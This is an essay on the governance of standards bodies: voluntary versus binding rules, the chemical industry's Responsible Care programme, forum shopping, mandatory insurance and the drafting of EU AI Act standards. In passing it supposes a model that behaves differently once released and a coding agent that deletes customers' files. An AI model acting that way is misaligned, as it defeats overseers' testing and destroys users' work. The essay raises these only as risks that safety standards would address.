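The IETF has few of the six features, yet the internet runs on its standards. A company that departs from them harms itself, because it has trouble exchanging data with everyone else. Simcoe calls such standards "self-enforcing". WebAuthn spread in much the same way. Do Not Track went through the same consortium as WebAuthn, with equally weak sanctions, but websites lost nothing by ignoring the signal, and most ignored it. The power to deny market access therefore matters most when firms gain little from complying. Other penalties can replace that power, as NERC's fines do.

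A body with a good backstop can lose ballots and still produce binding rules. Certificate issuers rejected the one-year limit and NERC's voters rejected the winter standard, but both requirements went ahead. Counting failed ballots is therefore a poor way to judge such a body.

Binding rules may even be harder to pass, because members know they will have to follow them. Texas RE, which oversees grid reliability in Texas under NERC, reports in its project summary that a standard on verifying computer models of power plants failed with 26.05% approval in January 2023 and failed again that July. The IETF results also suggest this, since commercial members slowed the documents that carried an endorsement but hardly affected the others.

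Deadlines seem to have helped NERC more than changes to its ordinary procedure. FERC split its order on solar, wind and battery equipment into three batches of standards. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), NERC filed the five standards of the second batch on 4 November 2025, exactly a year after the first deadline. NERC staff found only modest time savings when NERC shortened some comment periods in 2023 and let drafters skip the final ballot if support reached 85%. The comparison is rough because FERC sets deadlines for urgent subjects, which utilities may work harder on anyway.

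The veto column explains very little, because none of these bodies clearly gives a single member a veto. Simcoe (2013), in *Governing the Anti-commons*, reports that ISO, the IEC and the European bodies CEN and CENELEC also relaxed their definition of consensus, from unanimity to a two-thirds majority. This stops a lone objector from blocking a standard, but it would not have saved the ultra-wideband project, where each camp had well over a third of the votes. It also doesn't help when a company can decline to implement the standard, as Apple did with video in HTML5.

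### Tests, checks and limits on votes

Certificate lifetimes are well suited to a binding rule because a browser can check them by subtracting the start date from the end date. Many duties are harder to test, and *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2006) describes two patent disputes that show what difference the wording can make.

In 1992 the Video Electronics Standards Association approved a design for connecting graphics hardware to a computer's processor. Members' representatives, including Dell's, had certified that they knew of no patent the design would infringe. After manufacturers had sold 1.4 million computers using the design, Dell began telling them that they were violating a patent it had obtained in 1991. The Federal Trade Commission brought a complaint, and in 1995 Dell agreed not to enforce the patent.

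Rambus, a designer of memory chips, took part in the chip standards group JEDEC from 1992 to 1996. It disclosed only one patent filing and withheld a critical application from 1990, a plan its internal emails mentioned. A trial court found fraud, but in 2003 an appeals court held that JEDEC's policy required disclosure only of applications that anyone following the standard would necessarily infringe. Rambus could rely on this narrow reading because JEDEC's disclosure duty was loosely worded, whereas Dell had broken a specific written statement. The two cases aren't fully comparable, since Dell settled with a regulator and Rambus fought private companies in court.

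Testable requirements do not make agreement easier. Engineers could have measured whether a device met either ultra-wideband design, but the camps still deadlocked. A precise rule can lose votes because members can see exactly what they would have to give up. Do Not Track's drafters used softer wording for this reason.

Outside checks have failed in well-designed systems too, as at DigiNotar and Davis-Besse. Bodies that write interface standards often get by with less formal checks. Simcoe describes "plug fests", events where competing manufacturers connect their products to see whether they work together. Each manufacturer has a reason to find faults in the others' products, and a faulty connection is hard to hide. A shop that stores card numbers carelessly, however, may look normal until the numbers are stolen. Checks have to be more thorough where violations stay hidden like this, and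 the checker's independence matters more, yet card-security assessors work for the shops they assess.

Limits on the regulated firms' votes have a mixed record. Do Not Track in practice limited the advertisers' votes, but they could leave without penalty. Certificate issuers have enough votes to block any ballot, but they could not escape a rule that browser makers were ready to enforce.

Rules that limit each group's share of the votes, such as giving users a third, also achieve little unless the other groups turn up and vote. Simcoe cites Weiss and Sirbu's study of an Ethernet standard, which found that only 71 of 245 companies making compatible products had attended the committee's meetings. Individual users have less at stake, which helps explain why NERC is short of voters among electricity users.

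### Choosing a lenient forum

A sponsor (a firm that wants an endorsement for its technology) can often choose which body to ask. Sun, for example, took Java from one organisation to another in search of acceptable terms. *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) models this choice. The sponsor picks a body, which learns something about the proposal's quality that users cannot observe. The body endorses or rejects the proposal, and users then decide whether to adopt it. Bodies differ in how much weight they give to the sponsor's profit and to users' interests.

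Suppose that the hidden part of a proposal's value to users is equally likely to be anything from −100 to 100. Based on public information alone, users expect to lose 20 by adopting it. They will adopt it after an endorsement only if endorsed proposals have an average hidden value of at least 20. A lenient body that endorses every proposal with a hidden value above −60 is just strict enough, because values between −60 and 100 average 20. This gives the sponsor an 80% chance of an endorsement.

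Now suppose the proposal is less attractive and users expect to lose 80. The sponsor needs a body that endorses only values above 60, so its chance of endorsement falls to 20%. The sponsor can improve that chance with a concession, such as cheaper patent licences. If the concession is worth 30 to users, a body that endorses values above zero is strict enough, and the chance rises to 50%.

So the sponsor looks for the most lenient body whose endorsement will still persuade users. Sponsors with attractive proposals can go to more lenient bodies and make fewer concessions. A strict body's standards are therefore not necessarily better than a lenient one's, because sponsors may have brought the strict body the proposals that were hardest to persuade users to accept.

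Lerner and Tirole conclude that regulation can't improve on private choices when a standard is mildly attractive, and that partial regulation reduces welfare when the standard is more attractive. Both conclusions depend on adopters bearing the consequences of the standard they choose, unlike shops that choose a certificate issuer. If firms don't have to persuade the people a safety standard protects, they can choose the most lenient standards body.

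Having only one possible forum may therefore matter as much as the six features in the table. Utilities cannot take their grid standards to a rival of NERC, most brokers have to join FINRA, and the IETF has few competitors for the internet's core protocols. Sponsors of cloud standards, however, could choose among several bodies, and none of the resulting standards was widely adopted.

### Evidence from 59 standards bodies

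Chiao and colleagues tested this model on 59 standards bodies, nearly all in electronics, telecommunications and computing. They started with a published list of organisations and followed references to others until new lists added few names. They used charters, bylaws, interviews and a survey to record the rules in force in October 2002.

They scored each body from zero to four for friendliness towards sponsors, with one point each for being a special interest group (a narrow body that often promotes its own standard), admitting only corporations, approving standards by majority vote, and being founded after 1995. A separate score measured the concessions each body demanded, namely promises to license patents and to submit to its procedure for settling disputes.

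Friendlier bodies demanded fewer concessions, with a correlation of −0.53 between the two scores. Bodies that required members to use their dispute procedure averaged 0.4 on friendliness, compared with 1.6 for the rest. The relationship held within industries and was stronger for bodies with many rivals. Friendlier bodies also tended to work in fields with more mature standards, which fits the model if mature technology is easier to sell to users.

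These results only indirectly support limits on the regulated firms. Corporate membership and special interest groups were associated with weaker demands on members' patents, but the data do not show whether anyone adopted the standards or kept the promises. Only 9% of the bodies, about five organisations, had a dispute procedure, so that comparison rests on very few cases. Adding up four different signs of friendliness is also crude, as Chiao and colleagues admit.

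They count majority voting as friendly to sponsors because practitioners thought bodies that used it approved standards more readily. But easier approval helps whoever wants the standard to pass. In an interface body that is usually a firm with technology to sell, while in a safety body it may be the people who want protection, so majority voting could produce stricter safety standards.

### What Simcoe takes from fisheries and irrigation

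Simcoe's paper borrows from Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how communities manage fisheries, irrigation systems and other shared resources. She identified eight principles common to long-lasting arrangements. For example, the people affected by the rules could help change them, monitors answered to the users, penalties started mild and became harsher, and users had easy ways to settle disputes.

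A communication standard becomes more useful as more people adopt it, whereas a fishery is depleted when too many boats use it. Cutting off a farmer who takes too much water punishes him and saves water, but shutting a manufacturer out of a standard makes the network smaller for everyone else. Standards bodies are therefore reluctant to exclude manufacturers. They more often refuse them a certification logo, which only hurts a manufacturer if customers look for the logo.

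Simcoe finds that standards bodies largely follow Ostrom's principles, but he struggled to find examples of gradually rising penalties. These are easier to find in the bodies with binding rules. FINRA can fine a firm before suspending or expelling it, and the card networks rely mainly on charges. A body whose only penalty is expulsion may never use it.

Ostrom's principle that the people affected by rules should help to change them is hard to reconcile with limiting the influence of regulated parties. The card networks can ignore the principle because shops have no real alternative, though this causes resentment and perhaps worse rules. A voluntary body that ignored it would lose its members.

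Simcoe's argument is conceptual. He illustrates the principles with well-known standards bodies but does not score a sample of them or compare successes with failures. He also disclosed that Apple and Microsoft had paid him to consult on related issues.

### Problems with the comparison

Ten cases are too few to separate the effects of six features. Even with yes-or-no ratings, the features could combine in 64 ways, and the table covers only a handful. The ratings are also judgements made with the outcomes already known, which may have influenced them. Someone who didn't know how INPO turned out might rate its peer reviews as fully independent, or as not independent at all.

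Successful bodies are easier to study. Chiao and colleagues could include only organisations that still existed, because defunct ones rarely have a website with their bylaws. Rejected proposals can be hard to find as well. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole explain in *Fear of Rejection?* (2013) that certifiers may keep the names of failed applicants secret because applicants want to avoid the stigma and because secrecy can strengthen a certifier's market power. Many consortia with good rules and strong backing may have failed and been forgotten.

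Strong rules may also result from agreement instead of producing it. Simcoe notes that the small groups behind USB and Bluetooth settled the specifications and licensing terms before they published anything. They could set demanding rules for later members because the founders had already agreed. Similarly, all seven browser and software makers that voted in 2019 already favoured shorter certificate lifetimes, so they were unlikely to undercut one another when Apple acted.

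Changes within one body are better evidence, since its subject and most of its members stay the same. The clearest case is the seven certificate issuers that changed their votes after Apple's announcement, because it is hard to think of another reason for so many to switch within a year. NERC's rules became mandatory in 2007, but the 2003 blackout had also frightened the utilities, so any improvement can't be credited to the law alone. Evidence on limiting the regulated firms' power is weaker still, because the NASD changed its board and its enforcement budget together after the Nasdaq scandal, and either change could have made it stricter.

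## How safety requirements differ from technical interfaces

The bodies that did well without penalties, such as the IETF and the WebAuthn group, were writing technical interfaces, so their record can mislead anyone planning a safety standard.

### Agreement and enforcement

Suppose firm A has designed connector X and firm B has designed connector Y. Each cell gives A's profit first and then B's.

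| | B uses X | B uses Y |
|---|---|---|
| A uses X | 10, 8 | 0, 0 |
| A uses Y | 0, 0 | 8, 10 |

The firms may argue for years over which connector to use, but once they have chosen, nobody has to police the agreement. If both use X and B alone goes back to Y, B's payoff falls from 8 to 0.

Now suppose that each firm can test its AI models thoroughly before release, at a cost of 6. Each firm that tests makes a serious accident less likely. That is worth 4 to each of the two firms, because an accident at either one would damage public trust in both.

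| | B tests | B skips tests |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 2, 2 | −2, 4 |
| A skips tests | 4, −2 | 0, 0 |

Each firm would rather that both test than that neither does. But each earns 2 more by skipping the tests, whatever the other does, so even if they sincerely agree to test, both may still skip and earn zero. A penalty of more than 2 for skipping would make testing the better choice for each firm regardless of the other's choice, provided that someone can detect violations and collect the penalty.

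Even a well-enforced agreement between the firms may ignore everyone else's interests. If public trust were worth only 2 to each firm, testing by both would leave each at −2, so they would agree to skip the tests, even if an accident would do 100 in harm to the public. Enforcing promises would not be enough in that case, because neither firm would want to promise to test.

### The Model Context Protocol

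AI companies have already quickly adopted a shared technical interface, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), for connecting AI models to outside tools and data, such as a calendar or a company's database. Ten AI applications that each work with 100 tools would need 1,000 separate connectors without MCP, but only 110 implementations of the protocol with it, one for each application and each tool.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published MCP in November 2024. Its rival OpenAI announced support in March 2025, Google DeepMind followed in April, and Microsoft announced support in Windows in May. In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had set up under the Linux Foundation with OpenAI and the payments company Block. By then Anthropic counted more than 10,000 public MCP servers, the programs that offer tools through the protocol.

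The main rivals thus converged in about six months, while WebAuthn took three years. The rivals copied one firm's design, as other storage companies had copied Amazon's S3, so there was no committee to deadlock. They also had little invested in alternatives, so they lost little by using a competitor's protocol.

The parts of MCP that concern safety have not spread so easily. The first version had no standard way for a server to check who was connecting to it, and the maintainers added one in March 2025. Under the specification, a person "should" always be able to refuse a model's request to use a tool, but the protocol cannot enforce this. An application has to get the message format right to connect, but it works well without ever asking its user for permission, and some users will find that more convenient.

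### Responsible Care

The best evidence on voluntary safety standards among competing firms comes from the chemical industry. In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted the Responsible Care programme and made it a condition of membership.

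The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but let firms decide what results to aim for. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not say how much, so a company could have met it by using less paper in its offices. Each member assessed its own progress and submitted a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did so in the first decade.

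King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) compared members with other American chemical firms, using federal records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996. The records covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and line of business. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990, but they owned about a third of the plants.

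The firms that joined tended to be large, well known and focused on chemicals. They were also dirtier than other firms in the same line of business. After joining, they improved 0.045 points a year more slowly than non-members, on a scale where one point is roughly a standard deviation among comparable plants. When King and Lenox followed the same firms over time, the estimate was still negative but no longer statistically significant. Few firms had joined or left during the period, so this second test had few changes in membership to compare. Non-members' emissions fell about 11 percentage points a year faster after 1990 than before, while the decline in members' emissions sped up by less than two. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have shifted regulators' and activists' attention to firms outside it.

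Members and non-members may have differed in ways that these comparisons missed. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to account for this with data on 3,278 plants up to 2001. One of their methods used the circumstances of a firm's other plants to predict whether it would join Responsible Care. For instance, political pressure on a plant in New Jersey may push its owner to join without directly changing emissions from the owner's plant in Louisiana. They found that members' plants polluted 15.9% more than equivalent plants of non-members, at a time when the average plant was cutting pollution by 4% a year.

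The exact figure is somewhat uncertain. In an earlier draft with a slightly smaller sample, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* found no difference in most tests and an increase of 7–9% in a few. None of this work suggests that the programme reduced members' pollution on average, and that finding is much firmer than the claim that the programme increased their pollution.

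*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covers 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. It estimates that membership in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, prevented 2.99 serious accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. A second method, which paired members with similar non-members, gave an estimate of only 0.66 per 100.

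The smaller estimate, a cut of roughly 30% in members' accidents, is easier to believe than the 69% reduction. Members' plants had more accidents than other plants, 1.59 a year per 100 plants against 1.12. The 69% figure depends on the model's estimate that members would have had 4.31 without the programme, nearly four times the rate of other plants. The main result was also statistically significant only at the 10% level. A 30% cut would still be a good result for a programme without penalties.

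*Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a set of slides by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran on the same research, explains why the programme might reduce accidents but not pollution. An explosion injures a firm's own workers and raises its insurance costs, and managers can often prevent one by paying more attention. Cutting emissions usually takes expensive equipment, and most of the benefit goes to the neighbours. Accident prevention is therefore closer to a connector standard, where a firm gains from doing its part. AI developers could have a similar incentive to join an accident programme covering failures that hurt their own customers, such as a coding agent deleting their files.

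### Why a weak label attracts poor performers

A careless firm has more to gain from a good reputation than a careful one, because it is more likely to face lawsuits and inspections. Suppose an association charges 1 in dues, and its label is worth 4 to a careful firm and 6 to a careless one. Following the rules costs the careful firm 2 and the careless firm 8. If the association enforces its rules, the careful firm gains 1 by joining, while the careless firm would lose 3, so it stays out. If the association does not enforce them, the careless firm can join, ignore the rules and gain 5.

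The label loses value once outsiders realise that both clean and dirty firms carry it. If its value halves, a clean firm that keeps following the rules loses 1, so it either leaves or stops following them. A dirty firm still gains 2. The label can therefore end up covering mostly the firms it should have excluded, although King and Lenox found no sign that clean firms were leaving Responsible Care.

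The label did have value for the industry. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* examines how 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 affected the share prices of other chemical companies. Before Bhopal, a typical accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3% of their value, though this figure is rough because only a small part of the sample dates from then. Between Bhopal and Responsible Care it cost them 1.1%, and afterwards almost nothing. The losses shrank when the accident was at a member firm, and they shrank equally for members and non-members. If investors were right, the programme repaired the industry's reputation even though its members were cutting their pollution no faster than other firms. Barnett and King think that plant tours and open communication account for much of the improvement.

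The association later tightened the programme. It reportedly disciplined some members, and from 2005 it required certification by outside auditors. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 member and non-member plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 plants and found no discernible effect on accidents.

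One possible reason is that the auditors had little new to check. According to Quality Digest, a trade magazine, 87% of the programme went beyond legal requirements in 1988, but only 25% did by 2002, because the law had caught up. Another is that members benefited from the label anyway. *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (Li and Khanna, 2018) found that they had fewer planned government inspections, and possibly gentler ones, although their overall chance of an inspection was no lower. Outside audits help only if somebody acts on a bad result. The summary of King's research in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* lists the coercive power of campaign groups or regulators alongside impartial checks.

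### When leading firms want strict rules

The chemical companies wrote codes loose enough for almost any member to accept, as the five-firm example predicts. But in that example, every firm wanted as short a testing period as possible. Suppose instead that the 60-day firm already tests its models for 60 days because its customers demand it. A binding 60-day rule would require no extra testing from that firm and would delay every rival that tests for less. Economists call this raising rivals' costs, and it can make an established firm the strongest supporter of a strict rule.

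Compliance is often less of a burden for large firms because many of its costs do not depend on size. A $10 million audit costs 0.1% of annual revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue and 20% for a start-up with $50 million. In the early 1980s the economist Pashigian noted that large plants may comply with environmental rules more cheaply than small ones, but that regulators may watch small plants less closely, which would favor the small plants. Some rules avoid burdening small firms by applying only above a threshold.

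A voluntary standard that needs the support of reluctant firms will be weak, because those firms can refuse to sign or leave. Firms that already meet a strict rule can expect to gain from it only if it binds their rivals, so they need a law, a gatekeeper or enough votes to outvote the reluctant firms. The steel companies, for example, had reason to pack the conduit vote because states and cities would enforce the result. The same company may therefore back a vague text in a voluntary body and a demanding one in a legislature without changing its mind about safety.

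The two effects can also occur in a single document. Incumbents are likely to ask for strict rules on practices they already follow and mild rules on others. An AI standard might look strict because it requires expensive tests, even though the leading companies have run those tests for years and the standard contains few rules on how they use unreleased models internally.

A strict rule can still be a good one when a company profits from it. If 60 days of testing prevents serious harm, the company's profit is little more than a reason to check the evidence. In *Self Regulation and Antitrust*, a speech for the Federal Trade Commission, Pitofsky warned that self-regulation can let firms damage rivals they fear they cannot beat in the market. He thought clear and fair procedures could help prevent this, and that overly rigid antitrust rules should not block honest efforts at self-regulation.

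### What is particular to AI

Only a handful of companies build frontier models, which should help them cooperate. They deal with each other repeatedly, so each can threaten to stop testing if another cheats. In the testing table, suppose that the firms choose once a year whether to test, and value each year's profit at 70% of the previous year's. Testing forever is then worth 6.67 to each firm. A firm that cheats and is found out after one year gets 4 and nothing afterwards, so it does better by testing. If the others take two years to find out, cheating is worth 6.8, which is more than it would get by testing.

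AI safety standards are weakest at detecting violations. Checking a certificate's lifetime is simple, but nobody has a comparably settled way to test whether a model would help someone make a weapon, or whether it would behave differently once released. Two careful testers can disagree, and a company can choose the tests its model passes. The chemical industry was easier to study because federal law required plants to report their emissions. King and Lenox thought research like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries.

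An AI safety standard that took three years to write, as WebAuthn did, would describe models that companies had already replaced several times. A committee can keep up by writing more general rules, such as a duty to test for whatever dangers are currently plausible, but these are harder to enforce. It can also set a process for updating the tests, which works if the people in charge of the updates don't need every firm's consent.

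Much of the possible harm would fall on people who have never used the product. As with chemical emissions, the firm that pays for a precaution would get little of the benefit.

AI companies share a reputation, and a serious accident at one of them would probably bring public anger and new laws on all of them. In her study of industry codes, Nash finds that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts or considers unsafe. A fall in trust would therefore probably lead to an AI safety programme. Chemical companies' shared reputation gave them a reason to found Responsible Care and to be more open with the public, but it was not enough to make them cut emissions faster than firms outside the programme.

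### Courts and insurers as enforcers

A voluntary standard can affect a company's legal liability even if no regulator enforces it. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) argues that American courts may use published AI frameworks to decide whether a developer took reasonable care. A company that ignored a well-known standard would then be easier to sue. Following common practice is not a complete defence. In 1932, a court held a tugboat's owner negligent for not having a working radio receiver, although most tugboats lacked one, because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved.

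But courts act after the harm, and they cannot collect more than a company has. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when the damage it might do exceeds its assets, and such a firm has too little reason to be careful.

Mandatory insurance is one proposed remedy. An insurer can inspect a company, charge it more for taking risks, and refuse to cover it unless it follows certain practices. If the law forbids a company to operate without cover, insurers can stop it from operating by refusing to cover it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) makes the most detailed case for using mandatory insurance in frontier AI. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though it did not fund the research.

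Insurance can also make a company less careful, because it knows someone else will pay for accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout thinks an insurer's supervision is most likely to outweigh this effect for catastrophic accidents that harm people other than customers, because market pressure is weakest there and managers tend to underestimate remote risks. But he expects ordinary insurance to fail, because competing insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win business or settled for superficial checks, much as a sponsor's favourite standards body might.

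His preferred law would therefore cover only the catastrophic risks that policies usually exclude. It would encourage the main AI developers to form a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual they own together, and would bar each company from insuring itself through a subsidiary. This resembles the nuclear industry's arrangement, in which the mutual insurer takes INPO's ratings into account. A mutual would give each developer a financial reason to worry about the others' safety, but it would have to discipline its own owners.

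Limited insurance cover is a more basic problem. Suppose an accident that would cost the public $500 billion has a 1% chance of happening each year, and a precaution costing $1 billion a year would halve that chance. The precaution would prevent $2.5 billion of expected harm a year, so society should want it. A developer with $50 billion in assets would save only $250 million a year in expected losses, so it would not pay for the precaution. An insurer liable for at most $16 billion, roughly what the American nuclear industry's pool can pay, would save only $80 million a year in expected claims, so it would have even less reason to insist on the precaution. The insurer would save more than the precaution costs only if its cover exceeded $200 billion.

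Insurance could still enforce cheaper precautions, and even a founder confident of avoiding a remote disaster would have to pay a premium for that risk this year. A legislature would have to require the most expensive precautions directly or support the insurer with public money, and that support would bring back some of the moral hazard.

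## The European standards for the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, makes some AI precautions a legal duty. Its strictest requirements are for "high-risk" systems. Some of these serve sensitive purposes, such as sorting job applications, scoring credit and marking exams. Others are safety components in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts. A company that sells a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep logs, allow people to oversee the system and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

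Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details of the AI Act, but they have taken so long that the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems in July 2026.

### How a standard gets legal force

Since 1985, EU product laws have usually stated "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards bodies. The European Commission, the EU's executive, sends a request to one or more of the three recognised European bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. If they accept, a committee of experts drafts the standard. Outsiders can comment on the draft during a public enquiry, and the national standards bodies then normally hold a formal vote. The Commission checks the finished standard against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

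The reference brings a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must presume that a firm following the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can prove otherwise. For example, an authority might suspect that a company trained its tool for ranking job applicants on poor data. If the company followed a listed standard on data quality, the authority must show that the tool breaks the law anyway. If no such standard exists, the company must persuade the authority that its own methods were good enough. Firms don't have to use the standard, but most would rather follow a known text than argue about the meaning of "appropriate".

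The Commission can deny legal protection to companies that follow a finished standard by not publishing the standard's reference in the Official Journal of the European Union. A member state or the European Parliament can also object to a listed standard, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

CEN and CENELEC set up a committee for AI, JTC 21, in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the Act. Its members are national standards bodies, so it is not a consortium, but many of the experts those bodies appoint to write the drafts work for companies. The Commission asked for standards in ten areas: risk management, data quality, record keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment (checking that a system meets the requirements).

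If the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate, the Act also lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself, which carry the same presumption of conformity. On paper, this is a stronger power than FERC has over American grid standards.

### How the timetable slipped

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | Commission requests the standards, due by April 2025 |
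| July 2024 | EU publishes the final text of the AI Act |
| February 2025 | Commission reviews all the drafts and finds problems |
| June 2025 | Commission revises the request and extends the deadline to August 2025 |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures, aiming for the end of 2026 |
| July 2026 | EU postpones the high-risk duties; CEN and CENELEC adopt the first standard, EN 18286 |
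| October 2026 | Commission lists EN 18286 in the Official Journal |
| December 2027 | Duties begin for systems with sensitive uses |
| August 2028 | Duties begin for AI in regulated products |

By October 2025, both Commission deadlines had passed. That month, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC told JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the change as exceptional and temporary. The committee's working groups could still see each draft and make final comments before the public enquiry. If the enquiry went well, the national bodies would skip the formal vote, and JTC 21 would address the comments in the next version of the standard.

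Many experts objected to the way the committee was being run. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, an industry group, describes "heated debates" among the hundreds of people involved over working methods, participation rules and governance. He says the arguments reflected a real tension between finishing in time for the law and reaching broad agreement on something technically sound. The objectors were right to be concerned about the comments, because a flaw found during the enquiry can now remain in the published standard until its next edition, and companies may by then have built their procedures around it.

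In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties, which were due to start applying in August 2026. The EU adopted the change on 8 July 2026. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late standards, late guidance and member states that had not yet appointed authorities to enforce the Act. Systems with sensitive uses got sixteen more months, until 2 December 2027, and AI in regulated products got another year, until 2 August 2028.

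Four days later, CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, a standard on quality management systems for companies that provide AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). Its listing in the Official Journal took effect on 14 October. It was still the only listed standard a week later, when the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) was last updated, and the rest were in development.

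### Was the committee slow?

EN 18286 took 38 months from the Commission's request to adoption, about as long as WebAuthn, a much narrower standard, and less than half the IEC's average in 1991. JTC 21 was therefore late mostly relative to the law's timetable. The Commission first gave it 23 months to cover ten subjects, and the text of the Act was not final for the first 14.

The standards were also unusually hard to write. JTC 21 needs them to apply to both exam-marking software and medical devices, and several of the ten areas had no settled method. In *European standardization in flux* (2026), a study of how the EU influences the bodies writing AI standards, Hennessy and Mügge use bias as an example. Two statisticians can agree on how to measure bias in a hiring tool and still disagree about how much is acceptable, which is an ethical question that a technical committee has no special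 authority to answer.

The committee's size probably added to the delay. Hennessy and Mügge cite a count of more than 1,000 participating experts, the largest membership of any CEN-CENELEC technical committee. Smith calls it the largest and most inclusive structure that anyone in the standards community has seen, with people from 35 countries. The October 2025 drafting group was a late move towards the small committees that Gordon Bell recommended.

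CEN can adopt ISO standards whole, which might have saved time. In 2023, ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. But the Commission ruled that it did not meet the Act's quality management requirement, because its purpose and concept of risk were different. ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation manage AI in line with its own objectives, while the Act is about harm to other people's health, safety and rights. The ruling was sensible, but it meant that JTC 21 had to write a new standard and that firms already certified to ISO/IEC 42001 had to do more work.

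A waiting contest is harder to find in JTC 21, because it needs identifiable camps, like those in the ultra-wideband dispute, and the public accounts mention none. Smith describes quarrels about procedure. Companies presumably wanted the standards to match the methods they already used, and some may have held out for that, but the committee's records are closed, which rules out a study like Simcoe's of the IETF.

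### Who the experts represent

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, found that 55% of the 143 JTC 21 members it counted represented companies or consultancies, according to *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*. By contrast, the European Commission's February 2026 reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry cites a March 2025 questionnaire from the committee's own inclusiveness group. Civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the experts in the results.

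Both figures could be right, because a self-employed consultant might appear as a consultancy interest in the Observatory's count and as an independent expert in the questionnaire. If eight of the roughly 79 people the Observatory counted as corporate had called themselves independent, the corporate share would have fallen below half. The Observatory also covered only 143 members of a committee with more than 1,000 experts, and people who answer a questionnaire about inclusiveness may not be typical of the committee.

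Neither figure shows who controls the drafts. Groups with no connection to the large technology companies hold some of the influential posts. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, chairs the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the inclusiveness group, and the consumer association ANEC has experts in every working group. Users are better represented here than in most consortia, and the EU pays for part of this. ANEC receives about €1.37 million a year on average and the trade unions €366,000. That money has to cover all their standards work, not just AI, whereas a large company can send several full-time specialists to one committee.

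A company that wanted to capture the process would have to win over the drafters, then enough of the national bodies that adopt the standard, and then the Commission. It could more easily shape the many small technical choices that the other participants don't have time to examine.

### The Ombudsman case

Outsiders can't check any of this, because JTC 21 does not publish its minutes or a list of participants. CEN and CENELEC keep working documents within the participating organisations, and their code of conduct forbids experts to identify colleagues or their employers when reporting what those colleagues said. Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the minutes and agendas of one working group. In August 2025 the Commission replied that it held no documents showing the affiliations and did not receive the minutes directly. The reply was narrow,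 because some Commission officials can log in to the platform where CEN and CENELEC keep the committee's files. That platform records the national body that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer.

The Observatory had already complained in July 2025 to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. Its main argument relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016, in a case about building materials, the Court treated listed standards as part of EU law. In 2024 it ruled that the public has an overriding interest in access to them. The Observatory concluded that they should be written as openly as other EU law.

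The Commission answered that a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal lists it, so the judgments do not cover drafts and minutes. It added that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. The legal distinction holds up, but it is less convincing as policy, because by the time a standard becomes law, it already contains the choices that the public might want to contest.

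The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). In her view, the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, and it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them. She still encouraged it to press those bodies to be more open, and made a series of suggestions, which do not bind the Commission. She has no authority over CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations.

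### The Commission's part in the drafting

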